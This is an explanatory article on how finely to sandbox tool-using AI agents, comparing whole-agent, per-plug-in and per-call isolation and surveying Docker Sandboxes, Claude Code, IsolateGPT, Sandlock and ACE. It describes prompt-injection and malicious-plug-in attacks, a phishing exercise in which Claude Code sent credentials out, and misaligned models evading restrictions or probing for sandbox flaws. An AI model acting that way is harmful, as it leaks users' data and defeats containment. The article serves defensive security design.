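# How finely to sandbox AI agents that use tools: the whole agent, each plug-in or each call

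## What a sandbox separates, and where the boundary can be drawn

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach. Browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, phones run apps in them, and analysts open suspected viruses in them. Developers now also use them for AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task ends. Those actions can include running commands, changing files and sending data to outside services, so a mistake can do real damage. Developers can ask a person to approve each action, or they can restrict what the agent is able to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the second approach containment, and it relies mainly on sandboxes.

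How much to put inside one sandbox is an open design question. The boundary can enclose the whole agent, each plug-in (a component, often written by a third party, that offers the agent one or more tools) or each use of a tool. It can also separate the agent's control program from the code it runs. Practice varies. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that run every command in a container, a kind of sandbox explained below. Others rely on rules or on the user's approval, and one has a language model score each action for risk from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80.

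### The agent loop

An office agent might have four tools, each of which needs one resource. The file reader needs a folder of contracts. The shell, which runs commands and short programs, needs a scratch directory. Web search needs a connection to a search service, and e-mail needs access to a mailbox. A user might ask the agent to add up the value of the contracts, check that the suppliers are still trading, and e-mail a summary to a colleague.

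The model can do none of this by itself, since it only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness builds a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, a description of the working environment, and the user's request.
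2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a request for one action, such as reading a particular contract.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness carries it out or passes it to the tool concerned.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message instead of a tool call and control goes back to the user.

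The model never touches the machine directly, so a sandbox on the machine has to enclose the harness, the tools, or the processes that the tools start. The tools' results, however, all go into a single model context (the text that the model has before it). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this with an ordinary computer, where each running program has its own memory. The agents it examines have no deliberate policy for keeping the results of successive tool calls apart. The harness may drop old results when it summarises a long conversation, but only as a side effect. The paper proposes giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs, and argues that this is feasible.

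Sandboxing the tools does not keep text from different sources apart in the model's prompt. Even if the office agent's four tools were perfectly isolated from one another, text from a supplier's web page would still appear alongside text from the contracts in the prompt the model uses to write its next e-mail.

### What the code inside shares with the host

Programs use the disk, the network and other hardware by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them, according to the engineer's guide *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026). The common kinds of sandbox are easiest to tell apart by how much of the kernel the code inside shares with the host, the computer running the sandbox.

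A **process sandbox** uses operating-system rules to restrict a single program, which otherwise runs on the host like any other and shares the host's kernel. The coding agent Cursor uses this kind of sandbox and generates the rules from the project the user has open. The agent may read widely, but it may write only to the project and a temporary directory, and it needs approval to use the network.

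A **container** gives the code a private view of files, processes and network interfaces, but the code still runs on the host's kernel. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default and allows the rest, so a flaw in the host's kernel can expose every container on the machine.

A **user-space kernel** runs as an ordinary program between the code and the host's kernel, so the code no longer calls the host's kernel directly. The best-known example, gVisor, handles about 200 system calls itself and uses only about 70 of the host's, but it makes the code run somewhat slower. Anthropic uses gVisor for the chatbot Claude.ai (Willison, 2026).

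A **microVM** has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's. It shares the hypervisor (the part of the host that manages virtual machines) and a small program that simulates a few devices, such as a disk. A **full virtual machine** (VM) works the same way but simulates a more complete computer, so it starts more slowly and puts more code on the host's side of the boundary.

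The guide criticizes the habit of calling all of these "isolated", as if a system were either isolated or not. The kind of sandbox also doesn't determine what the code inside is allowed to do. Code in a microVM with unrestricted internet access can send out every secret it can read without escaping the sandbox.

### Four places for the boundary

When the boundary is drawn *round the whole agent*, the harness and all four tools of the office agent run in one sandbox. That sandbox must permit everything any of the tools needs, so code inside it can reach the contracts, the scratch directory, the search service and the mailbox. In the simplest version, the sandbox also holds the key that the harness uses to call the model. In *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, Chase (2026) quotes the developer Nuno Campos on the consequence that no part of the agent can have more privileges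 than its shell. For example, if the agent can search the web, any program that the model writes can search it too.

Drawing the boundary around each plug-in gives the office agent four sandboxes, each with one resource, that last for the whole session. The e-mail plug-in can reach the mailbox but cannot open the contracts folder. Apart from the mailbox, it gets only the text that the harness passes to it.

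When the boundary is drawn around each call, the harness creates a fresh sandbox for every tool call and destroys it when the result comes back. A call can then have narrower permissions than a plug-in, such as access to one contract rather than the whole folder, or to one recipient rather than the whole address book. But a file that one shell command writes is gone before the next command runs, unless the harness transfers it to the new sandbox.

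*Between the harness and the code it runs.* OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, calls the two sides "harness" and "compute". The harness stays on trusted machines with the agent loop, the approvals, the audit logs and the sensitive credentials. Compute is the sandbox, where commands run and files change. For the office agent, the shell and its scratch directory would go in the sandbox, while the other tools could stay beside the harness. Codex has this kind of boundary on the user's own computer. Bolin explains that its sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Plug-ins that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for them, run outside the sandbox and must provide their own safeguards.

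These placements can overlap. A design with a sandbox for each plug-in or each call usually leaves the harness outside as well. Unlike a plain split between harness and compute, it also separates the tools from one another.

### Granularity is not strength

Granularity is how much a designer places inside one sandbox, and boundary strength is how hard that sandbox is to break. The two are separate choices. A designer can give a single tool call its own microVM or put a whole agent in a weakly configured container. Anthropic's Claude Code, for programmers, and Claude Cowork, for general office work, cover several of the combinations. The table draws on Anthropic's comparison of the options for Claude Code, its description of Cowork for administrators, and an InfoQ (2026) report about Cowork's original design.

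| Product and setting | Inside the sandbox | Kind of sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandboxed shell tool | Shell commands and the processes they start | Process sandbox |
| Claude Code, sandbox runtime | The whole agent, including file tools and plug-ins | Process sandbox |
| Claude Code, development container | The whole agent | Container |
| Claude Code, virtual machine | The whole agent | VM |
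| Claude Cowork, original design | The whole agent | VM |
| Claude Cowork, design in the administrators' guide | Shell commands and code that the model writes | VM |

When a Claude Code user switches from the sandboxed shell tool to the sandbox runtime, the same kind of boundary encloses more of the agent. Moving from there to a container or a virtual machine (VM) changes the kind of boundary but not what it encloses. Cowork has used a VM in both of its designs, but the original enclosed the whole agent and the later one encloses only the code the agent runs. So "Cowork runs in a virtual machine" fairly described the original design but is only partly true of the later one, in which file access, web fetches and local plug-ins run directly on the user's computer under the application's own permission rules.

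Public arguments often confuse how strong a sandbox is with how much it encloses. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, urged the US government to favour virtual machines over containers, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of the advice the government received. That advice concerns strength and doesn't address whether the harness belongs inside the virtual machine. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that current systems isolate "at different granularities". Their first example is a separate cloud sandbox for each task, but their second is Claude Code's settings for how often a person must approve an action, which don't set the size of a sandbox. Similarly, a table of isolation levels in *Inside the Scaffold* has separate rows for Docker containers and for saved copies of a project that let a user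 undo an agent's changes.

In practice, overhead links the two choices. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a process sandbox for agents, argues that containers and microVMs involve too much machinery for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. Designers who want a new sandbox for every call therefore have a reason to accept a weaker kind.

### Three threats

Whether a boundary works depends on what it is meant to stop. The three threats that matter here come from faults in a plug-in's code, in the text that the agent reads, or in the model.

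**A malicious or faulty plug-in.** Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what it does after the user has approved it. A tool installed on the user's machine stays at a version the user can inspect. A compromised tool can do harm through both the code it runs and the text it returns directly into the model's context. A sandbox around the plug-in confines the code but doesn't stop the text from reaching the model.

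**Prompt injection** occurs when the model wrongly obeys text in a document or web page as an instruction, even though all the code works as intended. If a supplier's website contains such text, the office agent might read a contract and mail it to a stranger, with each tool acting within its permissions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, holds that this kind of attack has no counterpart in conventional security. OWASP (2025), a software-security foundation, lists the hijacking of an agent's goals and the compromise of its supply chain separately among its ten leading agent risks.

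InfoQ reports that in an exercise at Anthropic, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This was not strictly prompt injection, because the instruction came from the user. In either case, though, the model complies and the commands are valid, so the remaining protection is to limit which files the agent can read and where it can send data.

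NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists models that pursue misaligned objectives, even though nobody has tampered with them, as a separate risk. It puts models with deliberately planted backdoors in another category, but they pose much the same problem for a sandbox because the harmful behaviour again starts in the model. In mild cases, the model gets around a restriction without escaping the sandbox. Anthropic describes an agent without e-mail access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which its permissions allow. At the other extreme, a capable model tries to get out by searching for a flaw in the sandbox.

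Boundary strength matters most against a model that is looking for a way out, but many process sandboxes have a more modest purpose. On a programmer's laptop, the expected threat is an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused", according to a post on shayon.dev, which accepts that a determined attacker might get past such a sandbox. A sandbox's good record in everyday coding is therefore weak evidence of how well it would contain a model that is trying to escape.

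A survey of the research offers a way to say where each of these failures begins. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort the literature by five boundaries:

- *user-agent*, where a user's input should not override the instructions of the system and its developer;
- *agent-tool*, where a tool's descriptions and output should not take control of the agent's decisions;
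- *agent-execution*, where the model's decisions become real actions;
- *agent-agent*, where one agent's message should not command another;
- *system-environment*, where web pages, documents and stored memories should remain observations and not become orders.

These are interfaces at which trust can fail, not barriers that an operating system enforces, and only some of them correspond to a sandbox. The survey gives each interface a contract (*T*, *A*, *C*, *S*), which states how much trust, authority, capability and state may pass through it. A violation occurs only when what crosses exceeds the contract. In a chain of events *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the first interface violated is the primary boundary, and the survey treats everything after it as propagation. It acknowledges that deciding which violation came first takes judgement.

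By this rule, when a malicious plug-in returns manipulated output, the first failure is at the agent-tool boundary. When a model writes code to get at credentials, the first failure is at the agent-execution boundary, where a sandbox operates. In the case of the supplier's web page, the first failure is at the system-environment boundary, when the model treats an observation as an instruction, and the contract is e-mailed out only later. A sandbox around the tools, wherever its boundary is drawn, can only limit the consequences of a mistake the model has already made. Jing and colleagues also find that benchmarks for attacks through user input and outside content are relatively mature, while work on controlling execution is less systematic.

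## The case for isolating the whole agent

One reason to put the whole agent in a single sandbox is that its actions are hard to predict. A coding agent that has to fix a failing test might install a package, start a database, change a configuration file and write a script that it runs only once. A designer who sandboxes particular tools has to think of every way that code can start running, which isn't necessary when the sandbox contains the whole agent.

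### One boundary and one policy

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, argues in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that sandboxing tool calls leaves too much outside the sandbox. Many products sandbox only the shell. Hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically on certain events), the commands that launch local plug-ins, and the scripts in "skills" (add-on instructions for particular jobs) often run with no sandbox at all. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but not the other programs that the command then launches. Operating-system rules cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

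The team therefore recommends, but does not require, isolating the whole development environment and everything it launches. The three controls it does require are limits on outgoing network connections, a block on writing outside the project folder, and a block on changing the agent's configuration files.

With one boundary, there is also only one policy to get right. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in its own microVM, has the user set file access, network access and credentials before the agent starts. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) gives the reason: "An LLM deciding its own security boundaries is not a security model." Codex, by contrast, has a tool that lets the model request wider access during a session, according to *Inside the Scaffold*.

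A single policy is also easier for other people to check. The University of Cambridge's IT division, which is trying out Docker Sandboxes, recommends in *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* that each project keep a short file, next to its code, listing the extra network addresses the agent may reach. A colleague then sees any new address when reviewing changes to the project. But a single policy can be too loose. Docker warns that its default list of permitted addresses includes broad patterns, one of which covers many Google services besides the AI ones.

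### A normal computer inside

According to Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an agent inside a Docker sandbox has full administrator rights because it has to install packages and build software. The sandbox allows this and limits what the agent's actions can affect outside it. Docker also argues that if the environment inside is too limited, work moves back onto the user's own machine, and the boundary no longer protects anything.

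*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that a complete computer makes models more capable. The researchers gave seven models a container with Python, internet access and three tools: a shell, a file editor and a way to declare the task finished. They then compared the results with the same models' direct answers in six areas other than programming. GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8 to 97.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for following instructions rose from 59.3 to 72.0. In one chemistry task, which gave only the names of compounds, the model installed Java and a library that converts such names into molecular structures, which a designer would be unlikely to include in a fixed set of tools.

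The gains were uneven. GPT-5's score fell from 55.8 to 49.0 in biomedicine, and the small model Qwen3-4B's fell from 46.0 to 32.5 in mathematics. The models also date from 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. More importantly for the choice of boundary, the experiment compared having a computer with not having one. It supports giving the agent's code a full environment to run in, but the model would get the same benefit if the harness sat outside that environment.

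### From creation to disposal

A sandbox for a whole agent can have a short life. Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* describes the cycle for the version that runs on Docker's own machines:

1. The user creates a sandbox with a chosen agent in it. By default it has two processors and 4 GiB of memory, and it expires after an hour.
2. The user copies in the files that the task needs. This is a one-off copy, so later changes on one side don't appear on the other.
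3. The agent works, installing and changing whatever it likes.
4. The user copies out the result, which may be a single file.
5. The user removes the sandbox, and everything left in it disappears.

For the office agent, the contracts would go in and the summary would come out. Cheng and colleagues similarly put input documents in one folder and tell the model to write its answer to a particular file. At the end, the harness collects only that file, not the drafts and scripts around it.

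Programmers often want the agent to work on a project already on their own computer. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes two ways to share one. With a direct mount, the agent edits the user's actual files, and the changes appear immediately. Docker says that no boundary separates those edits from the user's machine, and some project files contain commands that run automatically when the user next builds or saves work. In clone mode, the agent can read the original project but edits a private copy, and its changes stay there until the user fetches them. Even then, the user has to review the changes as untrusted code before running them.

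A user can delete a sandbox that has gone wrong and start another, which makes mistakes easier to recover from. Deleting sandboxes also limits what an attacker could find. NVIDIA notes that a long-lived sandbox collects credentials, downloaded packages and code from earlier projects, and suggests destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine.

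But users have to keep up this habit themselves. Docker's local sandboxes last until someone removes them. If a user saves a cloud sandbox as a template, the template will include any credentials the agent wrote to the sandbox's files.

### Containers, and Docker's move to microVMs

*Inside the Scaffold* gives the best available picture of what coding agents actually do. Its author, Benjamin Rombaut, read the source code of 13 open-source agents, each at a fixed version. The study leaves out Claude Code and Cursor, whose source code is not public. The agents handle the model's commands in seven ways:

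| How the agent handles commands and changes | Agents |
|---|---|
| Runs commands in a Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Runs commands in a process sandbox | Codex CLI |
| Starts a separate shell process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| Runs commands in the user's ordinary shell | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| Saves copies of the project so that the user can undo changes | Cline |
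| Keeps file edits in memory and off the disk | Moatless Tools |
| Never lets the model run commands | Agentless |

Rombaut concludes that "no standard approach has emerged" for keeping agents safe as they gain autonomy. However, agents built for benchmarks, the standard tests of coding ability, usually run in containers. These agents run unattended, so nobody can approve each command. Interactive tools can rely on the user, as Aider does to check every proposed change.

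The five container-based agents are only partial examples of whole-agent isolation. In OpenHands, all the commands run in one container, as the whole-agent design requires, but the harness that controls the agent stays on the host. It sends instructions to a small server inside the container, which carries them out. DARS-Agent makes unusual use of disposable containers. It explores several solutions to a problem, and returns to an earlier point by resetting the container and repeating every action that led there.

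Docker, whose containers these agents use, decided in 2026 that containers were the wrong boundary for autonomous agents. C# Corner reported at the time that the first preview of Docker Sandboxes used containers. On 30 January, Docker (2026) announced a version that gives each agent a dedicated microVM. The main reason was that coding agents often need to build and run their own containers, which requires a Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers. An agent in a microVM can have a private daemon, while an agent in an ordinary container needs either extra privileges that weaken the isolation or access to the host's daemon and everything it controls.

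Docker also considered full virtual machines and the lightweight isolates that browsers use for web code. It found that full virtual machines start too slowly for short sessions, and an agent can't install system packages in an isolate. Docker then wrote its own microVM software because Firecracker, the best-known existing option, doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows. It introduced the cloud version in September.

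Docker sells this product, and its marketing makes stronger claims than its manuals. *Why MicroVMs* concludes that "there is no tradeoff", but Docker's technical page *Architecture* says the sandboxes use more resources than the alternatives because each has its own virtual machine and daemon. The developer on Docker's blog timed one software build at 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM, and attributed the difference to chance. That suggests a long session loses little speed, but one build is weak evidence, and the timing excludes the creation of the sandbox. In the same post, the developer acknowledges that start-up overhead adds up for anyone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute.

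The microVM also doesn't enclose every plug-in. Those that the user installs locally as MCP servers run on the host, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. An agent can therefore act outside its sandbox through these plug-ins, which weakens the claim that one boundary covers everything it does.

### The objection: every tool gets every permission

The permissions in a shared sandbox add up quickly. If tool *i* needs the set of permissions *P*ᵢ, the sandbox must grant the union

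*P* = *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₙ,

and code in any one tool can then use all of *P*. If each tool needs one resource that no other tool needs, each ends up with *n* − 1 that it has no use for, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) unnecessary permissions in all. The office agent's four tools have 12 between them. Ten such tools would have 90.

In a coding agent, for example, a web-search plug-in needs only a query and a connection to a search service. If it shares a sandbox with everything else, it can also read the source code and any keys stored there, and send them out over its network connection. Red Hat (2026), a software company, describes an agent used in running online services that searches logs, looks up performance figures and reads reports of past incidents. The logs may contain customers' personal information, and the agent holds credentials for all three systems. Red Hat points out that no sensible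 administrator would give a log-searching program the keys for deploying software, but an agent that does every job has to hold the keys for every job.

Docker's design does not separate the tools from one another. The agent can act as administrator inside the microVM, and Docker relies only on the microVM's outer boundary for isolation.

Defenders of the design can reply that the union matters only if it includes something worth taking, and that nothing valuable has to go inside the sandbox. This is a good answer for some work. An agent that solves published mathematics problems, or fixes a known bug in a public project, needs no secrets. The Cambridge division has a similar reason for using sandboxes. Its engineers' computers hold cloud credentials and access to systems that can affect live services, and most coding tasks need neither. Keeping both out of the sandbox removes the largest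 risk and does little to hinder the work.

The reply is weaker when the task itself needs a credential. Docker gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. When a request leaves the microVM, a program on the host swaps in the real key, so code inside can't copy it but can still send requests that use it. The same is true of SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other machines. Docker keeps the private keys on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can have data signed with them. If the office agent's mailbox worked this way, a malicious search plug-in couldn't steal the password, but it could still send e-mail in the user's name. Hiding the credential limits how long and from where an attacker can use it, but doesn't change the union of permissions.

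Private data is even harder to protect, because the agent often has to read it. The office agent, for example, has to open the contracts to add them up. Clone mode stops the agent from changing the original project but not from reading it. The agent can even read files that the user deliberately left out of the project's history, such as files of passwords, so Docker advises users to keep secrets elsewhere. Even an apparently empty sandbox contains the agent itself, and Chase points out that a company that runs its agent inside one exposes the agent's code and instructions to anyone who breaks in.

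Network limits reduce the risk of leaving secrets in an agent's environment, but they don't eliminate it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that in six months of testing agents, the company's red team repeatedly found readable secrets in the agents' own environments. In some cases the network restrictions held, but the agent disclosed the secrets in its replies to the user. The team's remedy was to remove long-lived secrets from the agent's reach and issue short-lived credentials with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

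The whole-agent design can follow part of this advice by using a new sandbox for each task and supplying only what that task requires. The union then covers one task's needs instead of everything the user might ask for. This helps most when tasks are narrow. The office agent's request is a single task, but it needs private contracts, a web connection and a mailbox. A user could split it into three sessions and carry the results between them by hand, but this would give up the single boundary.

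## The case for isolating each plug-in or each call

Splitting the office agent's work into separate sessions by hand would be tedious, but a harness can do something similar automatically by giving each tool its own sandbox. The reason to do this is the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each part of a system should get only the permissions its job needs. Phones apply it by making apps ask for access to the camera or the address book. For agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the examples of a weather plug-in, which doesn't need to read private e-mail, and a spreadsheet plug-in, which doesn't need an unrestricted shell.

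The rule matters most when users install plug-ins from people they don't know. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that works with its users' files, e-mail and calendars, can gain new abilities from third-party skills, some of which include their own programs. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. If each plug-in has its own sandbox, a harmful one can reach only what the user has granted to it, and the office agent's tools lose the 12 unnecessary permissions they hold in a shared sandbox.

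Each plug-in needs its own policy, and someone has to write it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes AgentBound, which automatically derives a policy for an MCP server from the server's source code. But Rashidi also finds that none of the enforcement methods in the survey deals with mistakes in the policy itself. If a policy accidentally gives the search plug-in access to the contracts folder, the sandbox will allow that access.

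### One lasting sandbox or many short ones

A lasting sandbox has to allow everything its plug-in might need during the session, while a fresh one can allow only what a single call needs. If *Q* is what one call may do, and *P*ᵢ and *P* are again the permissions of its plug-in and of the whole agent, then

*Q* ⊆ *P*ᵢ ⊆ *P*.

A fresh sandbox for each call also limits how long a compromise lasts. Suppose a malicious document exploits a bug in the file reader and takes control of it. In a lasting sandbox, the attacker's code may still be running when the file reader opens the next contract, and can read that one too. If the harness destroys the sandbox after each call, the file reader opens the next contract in a clean one.

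A permission that a user grants for one part of a task can stay valid after that part is finished. Rashidi calls this "lingering authority". The PORTICO system is designed to prevent it by issuing temporary permissions and withdrawing them as soon as the subtask ends.

Lasting sandboxes suit plug-ins that need to keep information between calls, such as a browser logged in to a website, and they have to start only once. The sandbox runtime that can enclose all of Claude Code can also enclose a single plug-in. According to the guide *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime*, the runtime's main use is to restrict which files and network addresses an MCP server can reach, without the overhead of a container.

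Creating a sandbox when a tool is called doesn't isolate each call if later calls reuse the sandbox. In an example from Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents' code on clusters of machines, the application creates a sandbox at the first tool call and reuses it for the rest of the session. It also saves copies of the sandbox's home directory so that the user can resume the session if the system has shut the sandbox down. Reusing the sandbox keeps the overhead low, but anything harmful that one call leaves behind is still there for the next, and may be in the saved copies too.

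### IsolateGPT: a hub and spokes

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, isolated more than the plug-in's code. Their system, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, also gives each plug-in its own language model and its own memory. They call plug-ins "apps", each isolated unit a "spoke", and the trusted part in the middle the "hub". One of their examples is a request to send an e-mail with a report attached from the user's cloud drive:

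1. The request goes to the hub. A language model there, the planner, reads the descriptions of the available apps and chooses the e-mail app, with the cloud drive as a likely helper.
2. The hub starts a spoke for the e-mail app and passes on the request. If the app needs personal data that the hub has stored, the hub asks the user before sharing it.
3. The e-mail spoke's own model makes a plan and finds that it needs a file from somewhere else. It can't contact another spoke directly, so it asks the hub for that function.
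4. The hub replies with the format that the request must follow and the format of the answer to expect. It uses a temporary identifier for the other app, so the e-mail app doesn't learn its name.
5. The e-mail spoke sends its request. If the user agrees, the hub passes it to the cloud-drive spoke. The file comes back by the same route, again with the user's permission.
6. The user approves the finished e-mail before it goes out, because nobody can take it back afterwards.

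The language models never exchange messages directly. An ordinary program in the hub and another in each spoke handle all the traffic and drop any message in the wrong format. These programs can check a date or a number automatically, but a person has to review free text because it may contain instructions. To reduce interruptions, users can grant a permission for a single use, for a session or permanently, but they can't grant permanent permission for something irreversible such as a purchase. The hub also warns the user about any request that was not in the plan it made before any app ran.

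Each spoke is a separate process, with operating-system rules that limit its system calls and resources. An app can contact only its own internet domain. This is a fairly ordinary process sandbox, and the unusual part of the design is the separation of the models.

To test IsolateGPT, the researchers built VanillaGPT, which had the same features and also used GPT-4 but ran every app in one shared environment. They ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take control of one another or steal data from one another or from the system's memory. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded, and many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised the malicious instructions. In IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user approved a request. Only 7.6% of the attacks produced a request, and each request carried a warning.

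These figures don't measure how often attacks would succeed with real users. The researchers assumed that people would refuse requests that came with a warning, but people who see many permission requests often stop reading them. Even so, a user who approved everything would have let through at most 7.6% of these attacks, compared with the 20.2% that succeeded without isolation.

The isolation also helped when nobody was attacking. In one case study, a fiction-writing app told the model to be imaginative and a medical app told it to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and persistent pain, VanillaGPT tried to follow both apps' instructions and produced a mixture of story and diagnosis, while IsolateGPT followed only the medical app's. In another, a travel app asked for "personal" information, and VanillaGPT passed it details of the user's heart surgery, whereas IsolateGPT asked the user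 first.

Tasks still worked about as well as before. Both systems gave correct final answers to every test query that used a single app or several independent apps, and to 95% of those in which apps had to cooperate. But most of these tasks were simple. In the test with several independent apps, the system had to copy out a piece of text using apps that each typed one letter of the alphabet. This test is good evidence that the messages got through, but only weak evidence of how well the system would handle long, complicated work.

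Wu and colleagues found that isolation added less than 30% to the time taken by about three-quarters of the 103 queries they tested. But 42 of the 103 used no app, so isolation had little to slow down. When a query used several apps, the average time rose from 30 to 65 seconds, and when apps had to cooperate it rose from 25 to 49 seconds. In both cases, more than 96% of the extra time went on planning and on retrieving stored information, which the hub and each spoke do separately. Most of the delay therefore probably came from repeating the models' work rather than from the operating-system sandbox. The timings also exclude any wait for the user's permission, because the researchers had the system grant every permission automatically.

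IsolateGPT isn't designed to prevent attacks within a single app. If a malicious e-mail takes over the e-mail app, the attacker can use everything that app is allowed to do, including reading other messages. Its isolation only stops the attack from spreading to other apps, such as a cloud drive. To limit the damage within the app, a designer has to divide the app's work, for example by giving the call that reads a message no permission to send one.

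### Sandlock: a policy for each command

Sandlock, a Linux process sandbox from the company Multikernel Technologies, starts fast enough to make that kind of division practical for every command. The company's own paper, *Sandlock*, co-written with a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time on one workstation.

Sandlock gives each command a policy that sets which folders it may read or change and which network addresses it may contact. Linux can enforce the fixed rules by itself. A small supervising program outside the sandbox examines requests that depend on what the command does while running, such as the address it tries to reach, before allowing them. If neither can safely decide whether to allow a request, Sandlock refuses it.

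The supervisor lets the harness tighten a policy partway through a task. A coding agent needs the network to install packages but often doesn't need it to run tests, so the harness can cut off the network when the test program starts. Sandlock can also allow some uses of a website and block others, so that a command may read from a service without sending anything to it. For encrypted connections, this works only if the command accepts a certificate from Sandlock that lets the supervisor read the traffic.

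Multikernel also uses Sandlock to divide a task into stages, to guard against what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent can read private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any of the three makes it much harder for hidden instructions to leak the data, but many tasks need all of them. Each stage runs in its own sandbox and passes its output to the next through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. The stage that reads untrusted text can run without network access, and the stage with network access can run without permission to open private files.

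The paper reports ten checks, all of which passed. In one, a stage without permission to open a private folder could not read it, although a neighbouring stage could. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary conditions, but none involved an attacker looking for flaws. The paper's claims don't cover flaws in the Linux kernel, and it recommends microVMs for hostile code on machines that many customers share.

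Existing agents can use Sandlock without changing their main loop, because the harness only has to wrap each command before running it. A plug-in can also stay open for the whole session and run each call in a separate sandbox, which combines the long-lived and short-lived designs. But Sandlock doesn't check the text that travels through the pipe, so malicious instructions that reach one stage can pass into the next as ordinary output.

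### Separate tools, one shared context

The same gap exists in agents that people already use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, from May 2026, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. None of the four deliberately isolated the results of successive tool calls from each other.

This was true even where the tools themselves had sandboxes. IronClaw was designed with security in mind. When it calls a tool directly, it runs the tool in WebAssembly, a format that gives code access only to what the surrounding program provides. The tool can use the agent's workspace and approved web addresses. Tools that connect through an MCP server don't get this protection, and text from both kinds of tool ends up in the same prompt.

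The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each agent, leaving out any that did not apply, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. NemoClaw is the most useful case for choosing a boundary because it puts all of OpenClaw inside one sandbox. It stopped four of the five attacks on the agent's own files, settings and credentials. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and stored memories inside the sandbox succeeded, including one in which a malicious skill read another skill's private log. Separate sandboxes for plug-ins would not have stopped all of these attacks, because some crossed between users who shared an agent.

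The main weakness of isolating the tools is the shared context. The model reads every tool's output and can call every tool, so output from one sandbox can influence calls to another. The code in plug-in *i* can reach only *P*ᵢ, but if the model follows instructions in the plug-in's output, the effects can extend to the whole of *P*. When text on a supplier's web page causes the office agent to e-mail out a contract, the e-mail plug-in receives a normal request from the harness, and nothing in that request shows that the web page prompted it.

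Per-call permissions can still help against hidden instructions if the harness sets them before the model reads anything untrusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to e-mail a summary to one colleague, and the harness allows e-mail only to that address. Instructions hidden in a web page then can't redirect the summary to anyone else, but they could still make the model include false information or private details the colleague shouldn't see.

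### Separating the contexts as well

A fuller answer is to give each tool a separate context and restrict what can pass between them. IsolateGPT did part of this by giving each app its own model, but its hub still had to choose the apps and handle their results. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that the isolation failed at the hub, which trusted apps' descriptions of themselves and let their output influence how it carried out the task. A malicious app could therefore affect the choice of apps, interrupt a task or change its course, even though its code stayed in its sandbox.

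ACE, the replacement that Li and colleagues built, makes a plan before any app can influence it. A model sees only the user's request and writes the steps in general terms. For the office agent, the steps would be to read the contract values, add them up, check each supplier and send the summary. The system then matches each step to an installed app. It considers each app separately, so one app's description can't discourage the model from choosing another.

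Before anything runs, ACE checks where the data will go. Each piece of data and each destination has a security label, and *x* ⊑ *y* means that information labelled *x* may flow to a place labelled *y*. Combining data labelled *x* and *y* produces data labelled *x* ⊔ *y*, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A summary that combines public company records with private contract values therefore counts as private. ACE would accept a plan that sends it to an approved colleague and reject one that sends it to a public search service.

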